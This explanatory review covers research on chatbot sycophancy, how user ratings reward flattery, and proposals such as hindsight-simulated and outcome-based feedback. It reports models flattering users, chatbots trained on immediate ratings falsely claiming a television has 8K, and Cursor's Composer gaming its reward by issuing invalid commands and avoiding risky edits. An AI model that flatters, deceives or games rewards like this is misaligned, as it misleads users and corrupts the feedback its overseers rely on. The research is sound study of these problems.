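These examples show what the grader counted as disempowering, but not how common the preference is, because the researchers picked them to illustrate it. In the first example, the user says they can't think straight and asks Claude to decide for them. Both replies tell them to stop and eat something. One gives orders, while the other adds that users know their own bodies best and asks what sounds more doable. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, they imply that people would choose the orders about 73% of the time. I would choose them too, and I doubt I'd regret it later.

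The grader was also noisy. The researchers found that it classified some replies differently for no apparent reason, and others with identical advice differently only because one included a phrase like "you know best". A model trained to satisfy this grader might learn to add such phrases without changing its advice.

### Raters, classifiers and the wish to defer

Anthropic expects users to give a thumbs up or down mostly to conversations that went unusually well or badly. Users absorbed in a grand theory may be especially eager to send feedback. If so, the ratings overstate how much the average user likes this treatment. But a company that trains on these ratings would be training on the same unrepresentative users, so the bias doesn't make the result less relevant to training.

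The classifiers make mistakes as well. On 50 conversations that a person had labelled, Opus 4.5 gave the same severity rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. A one-level error can matter, because conversations rated moderate or severe are flagged and those rated mild are not. Of the 110,000 conversations that passed the first filter, about 7,200 had moderate or severe potential for false beliefs. If Opus 4.5 wrongly raised 2% of the 110,000 from mild to moderate, about 2,200 of those 7,200 would be errors. When looking for users who treated Claude as their master, it also sometimes flagged people who had ordered Claude to call *them* master. The first filter, when the researchers tested it on 5,000 rated conversations, wrongly discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential.

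A single transcript doesn't show what happened after the conversation. Users who regret a message may never come back to say so, so the researchers think their figures for actualised harm are probably too low. They also don't know how the same person would have rated a franker reply. Experiments that randomly assign people to flattering or candid advice can test this directly.

Some users may want to hand over a decision and have good reasons to. Sharma and colleagues accept that their result could reflect a robust human desire to defer. In one of their moderate-severity groups, people had Claude write complete news articles for them to publish and told it to make the text hard for AI detectors to spot. That is bad for readers, but these people probably hadn't lost touch with their own values, since they wanted articles and got them. The same classifier also covers people who say they can't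 think without Claude, who are in a different position.

Anthropic also owns the conversations and built the models that classified them. The researchers published their prompts so that other companies can run the same analysis. Anthropic has since let three outside institutions design their own studies of Claude usage data.

### Reliance that a user would endorse

Claude's developers need some way to tell welcome deference from the harmful kind, and ratings don't provide one. Anthropic addresses this in *Claude's Constitution*, a long document about how it wants Claude to behave and a counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec. Anthropic released the constitution on 21 January 2026, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). Askell and Carlsmith, its main writers, define acceptable reliance as the kind that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks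 for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case relying on Claude is fine. It is different if they have said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about them having other support too.

This is very close to reflective endorsement as defined earlier, and it handles the case of the hungry worker better than the study's grader does. The worker would almost certainly endorse being told to eat, so Claude can tell them to. A user who wants confirmation that their colleagues are plotting against them would probably not endorse getting it if they knew the facts.

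Claude has to guess at a judgement that the user hasn't made, and it may know the user only from one conversation. If it guesses wrong, it can end up flattering users or lecturing adults about their choices. Askell and Carlsmith want to avoid both. They count moralising and condescension as failures, and say that users have the right to make decisions about their own lives.

The document also fills a role in training that user votes would otherwise fill. According to Anthropic, Claude uses it to write example conversations and replies and to rank possible replies, and the company can train later models on the results. These rankings reflect how well Claude thinks each reply fits the written principles, rather than whether a user liked it, so a flattered user has no direct influence on them.

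Evidence that this corrects for the bias in ratings is indirect and mixed. In the 2023 sycophancy study, a request for truthfulness improved a preference model's choices, so a written instruction can counteract some of what a model has learned from human ratings. But the principles that Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave their AI judges, such as social harmony, slightly increased unwarranted agreement, so the choice of instructions matters.

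Anthropic's own record doesn't settle the question. The company has trained Claude on written principles since 2023. They didn't prevent the conversations that the study flagged, though there might have been more such conversations without them. The new document came out after the study's data ended, so the results aren't evidence for or against it. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next, but much else changed between generations. Anthropic released the document without measurements of its effect on users, and asked readers to keep in mind the gap between intention and reality.

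To test this directly, researchers would train two copies of a model, one on users' votes and the other on rankings based on the principles, and give each to a random group of users. They would then have to tell those users where the advice had been wrong before asking what they thought of it. Otherwise, users who had come to believe something false would again give the advice a thumbs-up.

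## Experiments with people who received flattering advice

Randomised experiments can compare how people respond to flattering and candid advice, which the ratings of Claude conversations cannot do. After one conversation, people tend to prefer the flattering chatbot, even when its advice has made them less willing to apologise to someone. Results are more mixed in studies lasting several weeks, where people tire of a chatty personality but have not, so far, tired of a chatbot that agrees with them.

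### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other members vote on whether they were in the wrong. All the chosen posts were by people who had lost the vote, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. The researchers also tested the models on 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest actions. When the models clearly approved or disapproved of an action, they approved 47% of the time. The typical model gave such a clear reply to about 1,430 of the statements, so it openly endorsed roughly a tenth of the full set.

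The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The flattering version endorsed users about as often as commercial products do, and the other version disapproved of what they had done.

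Participants answered on seven-point scales. The table shows the difference in answers between people who got flattering advice and people who got candid advice.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Quality of the advice | Trust in the adviser's ability | Wish to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.83 |
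| Imagined dispute, source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.68 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.43 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received candid advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. This analysis was exploratory, but its results are consistent with the ratings.

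Flattery changed people's opinion of themselves more than their opinion of the chatbot. In the live chat, it raised their sense of being in the right by about a point and their rating of the advice's quality by about half a point. Points on different questions aren't strictly comparable, but a company that collects only ratings would see a mild preference for flattery and miss its effect on the quarrel. Strong optimisation can amplify even a mild preference, as Shapira and colleagues showed.

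The persuasion may partly explain the high ratings. Someone who comes away sure they were right will naturally think the chatbot judged the dispute well. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and the effects in the second experiment were larger among people who considered their adviser objective.

A friendlier tone made no significant difference to how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. Telling people that a reply came from an AI instead of a person lowered their trust in it but didn't weaken its influence. Just removing a chatbot's gushing language or labeling its advice as AI-generated would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

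### Flattery compared with what?

The biggest weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues left it out because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The differences in the table could therefore mean that flattery makes people stubborn, that criticism makes them contrite, or some of both. In the live chat, the researchers also heard only one side, so nobody knows who was at fault, and some people may have been right not to apologise.

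Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot. GPT-4o drafted each reply, and a second pass removed any validating phrases. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either this chatbot or a flattering one. The flattering one didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, but the result suggests that criticism accounts for a good part of the gap they found. If so, a neutral chatbot wouldn't do much to get people to apologise, and a company that wanted this benefit would have to release a chatbot that disagrees with its users.

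Users would probably prefer a chatbot that validates them to one that challenges them. The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment that Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Their 438 participants each discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated their thoughts, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions. People found the validating chatbot more appealing, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who got the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth.

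The unmodified chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one, which means the ordinary product was already at the flattering end of the comparison. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that commercial models usually back the user.

Hall and Hart read the longer messages as a sign of deeper thought. That is plausible, but people also write more when they are defending themselves. Lee notes that the experiment didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision. Lee also reports only the direction of the differences, so it is hard to say how much enjoyment people gave up for how much extra thought. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about engagement metrics, since a company would have preferred the challenging chatbot if it counted words typed and the validating one if it asked people whether they wanted to return.

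People seem to react similarly when the subject is politics. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) reports on University of Michigan research in which people turned against chatbots that disagreed with them on social issues. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments, two with more than 1,000 participants each, in which talking to an agreeable chatbot about a political issue made people's attitudes more extreme.

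### Warmth over four weeks

All of these participants gave their ratings before they could have apologised, or refused to, and seen the result. The chatbot was also new to them, and one session can't show whether people tire of praise, come to rely on it or begin to expect it from their friends.

The longest and most detailed test is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B with a *steering vector*, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. They made five versions of the chatbot by changing the vector's strength. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user,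 while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers also varied the topic, so some people discussed personal matters and others discussed politics.

In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people got bored with the warm versions and partly because they began to like the cold ones. If the gap closed steadily, a seven-day A/B test like Meta's would have recorded an average advantage of about 10 points, more than twice what was left at the end of the month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences "systematically overestimate people's long-term approval" of this behaviour. Participants never found the warm versions more helpful, and although these versions lifted people's mood slightly more after a conversation,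 that benefit also faded.

Participants' desire to continue followed a different course from their liking. Psychologists distinguish enjoying something from being driven to seek it out, since a gambler, for example, can keep playing without enjoying it. Each week Kirk and colleagues asked participants how sad they felt when conversations ended. People with warm versions scored 6 points higher, and sadness rose over the month. At the end, they were also 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the same question a month later, and warmth made no detectable difference.

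The evidence that wanting grows over time is weaker than the evidence that warmth increases it. Sadness rose for everyone, including people with the cold versions, and mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. It rose slightly faster with the warm versions, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Participants could also spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. On average, warm versions drew no more goodbyes than cold ones, because the coldest version also drew many.

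Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and their wanting had gone up or down. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers regard as a sign of developing dependency. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 people who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 with both a warm chatbot and personal topics. These figures call for some caution because everyone was placed in one of four groups, so someone whose feelings hardly changed could be counted as showing the pattern.

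Using a warm chatbot for four weeks made no measurable difference to loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being. This counts against the idea that people grow attached to the chatbot because it benefits them, but it also means that the average participant was not measurably harmed.

### Agreement over three weeks

A chatbot can be warm without telling people that they are right, so Kirk and colleagues' results don't establish the effects of flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues tested agreement more directly. In the longest of their five studies, 1,364 American adults either used no chatbot or had 12 conversations over three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging one. The conversations were about personal matters in which the user might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbots had the same instructions on tone and differed only in how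 they responded to the user's views.

People's liking for agreement faded little over the three-week study. Throughout, those with the flattering chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and reported stronger intentions to act on the advice than those with the neutral one. Most of these ratings stayed level or slipped slightly, but people felt increasingly understood. This rating rose faster with the flattering chatbot, even though the researchers wiped the chatbot's memory after every conversation.

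The negative effects were small and mostly concerned participants' relationships with other people. Participants with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent about as much time with others as before. When asked where they would go for personal advice, they put the chatbot 0.37 points closer to friends and family on a seven-point scale. In a separate study of 592 people, a single flattering conversation led participants to expect that a friend or partner would take slightly more effort to understand them, and to feel less need to talk the problem over again.

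Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. Consistent with this, people with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by humans than by the chatbot, compared with only 0.13 points for people with the flattering one. Statistically, this narrower gap explained 41% of the drop in satisfaction. However, the researchers didn't randomise the gap, so something else could have caused both the narrower gap and the drop. The group without a chatbot took only the first and last surveys, so the flattering chatbot can only be compared with the neutral one. Neutral advice may have made people a little happier with their friends, rather than flattery making them less happy.

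Several feared effects didn't appear. The flattering chatbot didn't change people's intellectual humility. Three weeks of using it also didn't lead people to rate themselves further above the average person, though the single political conversations that PsyPost describes did. Mood and emotional well-being over the three weeks didn't differ either.

### Does the taste fade?

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt less understood by their chatbot as the weeks passed, and the drop was steeper with the warm versions. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people felt more understood. The studies used different models, countries and questions, so their results may not really conflict. But there is also good reason to expect people's responses to warmth and agreement to change differently over time. A chatbot's jokes and invented feelings are similar from day to day, whereas its agreement concerns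 whatever the user is worried about that day, so people may tire of its personality faster than they tire of being told they were right.

On this evidence, users seem unlikely to grow out of flattery by themselves. They keep most of their preference for a chatbot that agrees with them for at least three weeks, though they lose some of their preference for one that acts like a friend, which a company could detect with a month-long test. Nobody has run such an experiment for a year. The slow decline Kirk and colleagues saw would have erased the advantage of the warm versions in about two more weeks if it had continued at the same rate, but it may well have levelled off first.

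Researchers who collected two weeks of people's conversations found that memory and user profiles often make a model more agreeable over time (MIT EECS, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*). Ibrahim and colleagues switched memory off, so the flattery their participants received stayed constant, whereas for real users it might increase. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot with memory and found hardly any effect on liking or well-being, which suggests that the extra harm from memory may be modest.

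### Loneliness and dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people sent more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 each per day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They didn't vary how much the chatbot agreed with people, so the trial offers less evidence about flattery than its subject suggests.

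Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but less emotional dependence. Kirk and colleagues compared personal topics with politics and found that personal topics increased people's reliance on the chatbot by about 9 points out of 100. The two trials measured different things against different baselines, but they don't support a simple rule for companies, such as steering users away from talking about their private lives.

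In the trial, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how much to chat, and lonely people may have had more time and more reason to do so. Still, it is a problem for treating time spent as a sign of value, because the heaviest users did worst on these measures.

A supportive chatbot may also do less for loneliness than ordinary contact with another person. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports on a two-week study by Li and colleagues. They assigned 296 students in their first term at university to talk to a highly supportive chatbot, text a stranger or write a short daily journal entry. New students are unusually lonely and surrounded by potential friends, so texting a stranger may help them more than it would help a housebound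 pensioner.

### Users who notice, and users who want it anyway

Many people dislike flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users complained about replies that opened by calling an ordinary question beautiful or brilliant. Some tested ChatGPT for flattery, for example by proposing a business idea they knew was bad or presenting their own work as someone else's. Others put the same question to several chatbots, or noticed that ChatGPT reversed its opinion when they rephrased the question. Many had written instructions to make it more critical.

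The researchers estimated that about 9% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy and 1.4% dealt with addiction to it. These figures come from word counts, and people who post about ChatGPT are not typical users, so they are weak evidence of how common the dislike is. The descriptions of how people detect flattery are more useful. Most of the signs are stylistic, such as superlatives, or require the user to know the right answer already. Neither kind helps someone asking whether they were unfair to their brother. Cheng and colleagues' participants called the chatbot that took their side fair, as one would expect if people recognise compliments as flattery but mistake agreement for good judgement.

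Too much flattery or warmth can backfire. Noshin and colleagues cite an experiment in which sycophancy lowered trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because people found the combination insincere. Cheng and colleagues saw a hint of this in their own results, where flattery increased people's trust in the adviser's integrity, but by less when the reply had a warm, human style. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, moderately warm versions were the most popular, and the warmest put some people off. This reaction gives users little protection, because a company that tunes its chatbot for approval will settle on the most popular level of warmth. By Kirk and colleagues' measurements, the typical model released in 2025 was already close to that level.

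Other users know that they are getting flattery and like it, as TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* illustrates. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people discuss a problem of their own with three unlabelled chatbots, for three turns each, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, so they weren't obviously mistaken about what they were choosing. The other 45% chose one of the other two chatbots, so a company that made every chatbot flattering would disappoint a large minority.

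The case for validation is strongest when people aren't asking for an assessment. Noshin and colleagues found that some users dealing with trauma, mental illness or long isolation deliberately sought affirming replies because these helped them cope. Such users may already have heard plenty of criticism. Coldness can also hurt people. In Kirk and colleagues' study, 16% of participants who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

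Reddit posts can't show that affirmation helped in the long run, and the month-long trial found no lasting benefit from warmth. But that trial studied the general population, where a benefit to a small group of isolated people could easily go undetected in the average. To settle this, researchers would have to recruit people in distress and randomly withhold comfort from some of them, which is difficult to justify.

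A chatbot can be warm without agreeing with the user. Cheng and colleagues tested candid replies in both warm and plain styles, and people who read the warm ones were no less willing to make amends than those who read the plain ones. A chatbot could comfort a person about a quarrel and still mention what the other side might be feeling. These experiments don't show whether users would like that combination as much as pure agreement over several months.

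### What the researchers measured

Most of these findings rest on what participants said about themselves. The table gives the main outcomes by type.

| Study | Length | Self-report | Behaviour | Judgement by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | One session | Rightness, willingness to repair, quality, trust, wish to return | Apologies in letters | Forum votes on the imagined disputes |
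| Hall and Hart | One session | Appeal, enjoyment, learning, wish to return | Length and depth of messages | – |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | Feeling understood, helpfulness, social satisfaction | Choice of chatbot, in a separate single session | – |
| OpenAI and MIT Media Lab | Four weeks | Loneliness, dependence, problematic use | Amount of use | – |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Liking, attachment, well-being | Saying goodbye | – |

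Self-reports are a reasonable way to measure loneliness, since nobody else can feel it, and OpenAI and MIT used established questionnaires for this in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). But self-reports are a poor way to find out whether somebody treated a friend badly. It would be better to ask the friend, which none of these researchers did.

The behaviour in the table also differs from what companies track. OpenAI and Meta track whether users come back of their own accord. In the longer studies, researchers paid people to come back, with $100 for completing the OpenAI and MIT trial and a $10 bonus on top of hourly pay in Ibrahim and colleagues' study. Participants who had tired of the compliments therefore still had a good reason to stay. The studies can show whether ratings fell or held up, but not how many people would have quit without the payments.

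People also act on AI advice outside the laboratory. Lee cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had recently used generative AI, of whom 44% had used it for mental health or counselling. Among those, 18% said they had followed its advice on a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey didn't measure how flattering the advice had been.

None of the five studies measured whether people were later satisfied with a particular piece of advice. Wanting to return to a chatbot after three weeks is a judgement of the chatbot, and a person can enjoy using it while regretting that they followed its advice. Ibrahim and colleagues were well placed to ask about this, because they chose topics where validation could be harmful and surveyed participants about what they had done because of the advice. A participant who ended a friendship in the first week would have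 had two weeks to find out whether they missed it.

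## Collecting ratings after the outcome is known

A company that wants to train on later satisfaction could let users act on the advice and ask for a rating once they know how it went. That is slow, and it is hard to justify letting people suffer from bad advice to get better training data. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates what would follow from the advice and shows that to the rater before asking for a rating. The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, worked well for shopping advice, where a buyer soon finds out whether the chatbot told the truth. It is much less clear how to use it for advice about a marriage or a belief.

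### Forecasts and outcomes

Write y for the chatbot's reply and a for what the user does after reading it. Let s stand for the facts that decide how things turn out, such as which features a television has, and U(s, a) for the value of the result to the user. In simplified form,

immediate rating ≈ average of U(s, a), with s drawn from b(s | y)

hindsight rating ≈ average of U(s, a), with s drawn from p(s)

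Here b(s | y) is what the user believes about the facts after reading the reply, and p(s) is the simulator's own estimate. The researchers keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt so that the reply can't influence that estimate.

The reply affects both ratings through the user's choice, a, as it should, because good advice leads to better choices. But it also affects the immediate rating through the user's beliefs, so a chatbot can raise that rating by making people too hopeful about whatever they choose. False hope doesn't raise the hindsight rating, because once the user has chosen, the outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot promised.

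### An 8K television

In the main test, a customer asks a shop's chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see a table of their features, but the customer can't. One customer needs a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture, and would like to pay as little as possible. Liang and colleagues score the result as follows:

U = 0 if the customer buys nothing

U = −1 if the customer buys a product that lacks the required feature

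U = (lowest price of any suitable product) / (price paid) otherwise

If two of the televisions have 8K and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

In one example, none of the three televisions had 8K. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while one trained with hindsight said that none did. Suppose the customer is 90% sure that the first chatbot's claim is true and buys the cheaper of those two televisions. They expect a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

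| Reply | Customer's choice | Score the customer expects | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two televisions have 8K (false) | Buys the cheaper one | 0.8 | −1 |
| None has 8K (true) | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

A customer who rates the chatbot before the television arrives will prefer the lie, because the truth would leave them without a television. Once it arrives, they will wish the chatbot had told them the truth.

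### What the proof assumes

Liang and colleagues prove that if raters see enough of what follows, their choices come close to those of someone who could see everything that ever follows. Suppose raters see N steps after the conversation, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before it, with γ below 1. The difference in value they see between two outcomes is then off by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

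where r_max and r_min are the best and worst rewards that a single step can bring. The fraction is the largest difference there could ever be, so γ^(N+1) is the share of it that raters might be missing. With γ at 0.9, that share is about 4% after 30 steps.

This guarantee is weak when the consequences are slow to appear. If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, a rater who sees a month of consequences could still be missing 73% of the possible difference. The rater would need to see about 300 days of consequences to bring that down to 5%.

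The proof also assumes that raters choose between outcomes according to the Bradley–Terry formula and that the user's preferences stay the same, which matters for personal advice.

The proof also doesn't cover a simulator that predicts outcomes incorrectly. Liang and colleagues argue that such errors are less dangerous than a user's false hopes because the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulation. That is true, but the chatbot can still learn to exploit existing errors. If a simulator always predicts that family confrontations will end in reconciliation, training will reward a chatbot for recommending them.

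### Training on simulated customers

The researchers trained two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and judged the service. For each kind of advice, it compared 10,000 pairs of conversations, one from each of two chatbots, and chose the more satisfying conversation in each pair. In most tests it had only *partial hindsight*, meaning it wasn't shown how the options the customer turned down would have worked out.

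The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that, unlike DPO, uses a separate reward model. Scores in both columns range from −1 to 1.

| Training method | When the judge chose | Customer satisfaction | Actual score (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
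| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, the simulated customers reported nearly the maximum satisfaction but would have been much better off buying nothing. Hindsight feedback fixed most of this. The score of 0.18 is still only slightly better than buying nothing, though no chatbot could average 1 if some customers want a feature that no product has.

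The training also affected how the models behaved outside the shop. On a set of hallucination tests, which measure how well a model avoids or recognises made-up information, Llama-3-8B's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight and fell to 0.43 with immediate feedback. Hindsight apparently did little to reduce sycophancy. A measure of how much the model's answers shift with the user's preferences fell from 0.685 to 0.667 with hindsight and rose to 0.700 with immediate feedback.

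### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research. Each person got a shopping task with a required feature and consulted one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained with immediate feedback and the other with hindsight. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

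| | Trained with immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual score (U) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for a company that relies on thumbs-up ratings, and its difference of 0.05 is well within what chance would produce with about 100 people per chatbot. In an A/B test that counted only immediate ratings, the two chatbots would have looked equally good, even though most of one chatbot's buyers ended up wanting their money back. For the chatbot trained with immediate feedback, people's initial satisfaction was not significantly correlated with how well they had actually done.

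The study took about five minutes, so the "afterwards" ratings came only a few minutes later. Participants didn't spend their own money or live with the television. The chatbots' replies were written in advance for only ten shopping tasks, so the evidence is weaker than you might expect from 200 participants. But the hindsight version consistently did better across the tasks, and the differences were large, so the result is probably not due to chance.

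### Does it work outside the shop?

The comparison probably overstates how much a real company would gain from hindsight. The chatbot trained with immediate feedback had no separate reward for accuracy, while OpenAI and others combine several rewards. In this shop, a company could also check the chatbot's claims against the product table, which would catch the lie about 8K without simulating anything.

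Rating a chatbot's reply after the outcome is known has an advantage over fact-checking when the reply misleads without lying. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which includes tests on a marketplace dataset, reports that RLHF makes models more indifferent to the truth. One behaviour it examines is paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. A fact-checker might approve every sentence of such a reply, but a rater who sees that the customer bought the wrong television would still mark it down.

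Raters still can't penalise errors they never discover. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two machines had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 one did, and the customer bought it. The purchase met the requirement, so a rater who never learned about the cheaper machine would have considered it a success.

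Raters with partial hindsight can also miss bad advice not to act. Someone who turns down a good product or job because of the chatbot's advice will usually never discover the mistake. A chatbot trained on their ratings could become too cautious, because people notice a bad purchase more easily than a missed opportunity.

A language model also supplied all the training feedback. In a check of ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people, the model agreed with the majority every time. That is reassuring for shopping, but with ten scenarios, a judge that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still get a perfect score about once in 18 tries. Majority votes also hide disagreement, and people are likely to disagree more about how to treat a difficult parent than about whether a television has 8K resolution.

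It is hard to know how the results would change with models as capable as current chatbots. Liang and colleagues expect hindsight to work better as models get better at predicting outcomes, but a more capable chatbot might also be better at finding the simulator's mistakes.

### Simulating slower outcomes

Researchers have begun to simulate longer stretches of people's lives. In *E2Sim*, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe a simulator in which a person's actions have delayed effects on their work and home life, and each character knows only what they could have observed. They suggest using it to train assistants that help someone over a long period. In one 60-day simulation, it produced more meaningful storylines and fewer near-identical actions than four simpler methods. However, a company would need to know whether real people's lives tend to go the same way before using the simulator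 to train a chatbot on the consequences of its advice.

Simulated outcomes may also contain little new information. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that imagine the result of each possible action before choosing one. It finds that self-written simulations mostly restate knowledge the model already had. It also cites earlier work in which an agent chose far better when it could see the actual outcomes in advance.

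In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot's own model simulated outcomes well enough, presumably because the shop had already recorded the relevant facts. No such record exists for whether a friend will forgive someone. If the model wrongly predicts forgiveness, a rater given simulated hindsight will see that forgiveness as though it had happened.

### Kept edits, returned goods and follow-up messages

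Using real outcomes avoids the simulator's mistakes, and programming produces many outcomes quickly. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on how programmers respond to its work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it, and can release a new version about every five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

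Composer learned two ways to avoid penalties without writing better code. To edit a file or run a program, it has to issue a command in the right format, and Cursor originally threw away training examples in which the command was invalid. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from being penalized. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Meta's heart-trained chatbots instead asked too few questions. Clarifying questions are often useful, but neither reward measured whether a particular question was useful.

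Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real people trying to get work done, and that each attempt shows the company what to fix. They caught both of these problems, but users can only complain about what they notice. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, whereas a security flaw may stay hidden for months. Someone who doesn't read the code will also keep a bad edit as readily as a good one. The company expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will be judging finished work.

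Shops could learn from returned goods in a similar way. Liang and colleagues believe that existing shopping assistants, such as Amazon's Rufus, learn from customers' satisfaction with the conversation rather than from whether the purchase suited them. Retailers already record returns, so they could link each one to the advice that came before it. The signal would be noisy, since people keep things they regret buying to avoid the nuisance of returning them, and return good products that don't fit. No retailer seems to have published a test of this, so the keep-or-return choice in the 200-person study is the closest evidence.

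For most chatbots, the easiest outcome to collect is the user's next message. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn it into a training signal without a reward model. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each word in its original reply. With x for the conversation so far and o for the next message, the signal for a word is

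log [ P(word | x, o) / P(word | x) ]

counting the words before it in the reply as given. If seeing a complaint makes a word half as likely, its signal is −0.69, and training makes the model less likely to use that word in similar conversations. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model answers yes but adds that water is wet, the user objects, and the method penalises the extra words. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents, rescoring a recorded action once its actual result is visible.

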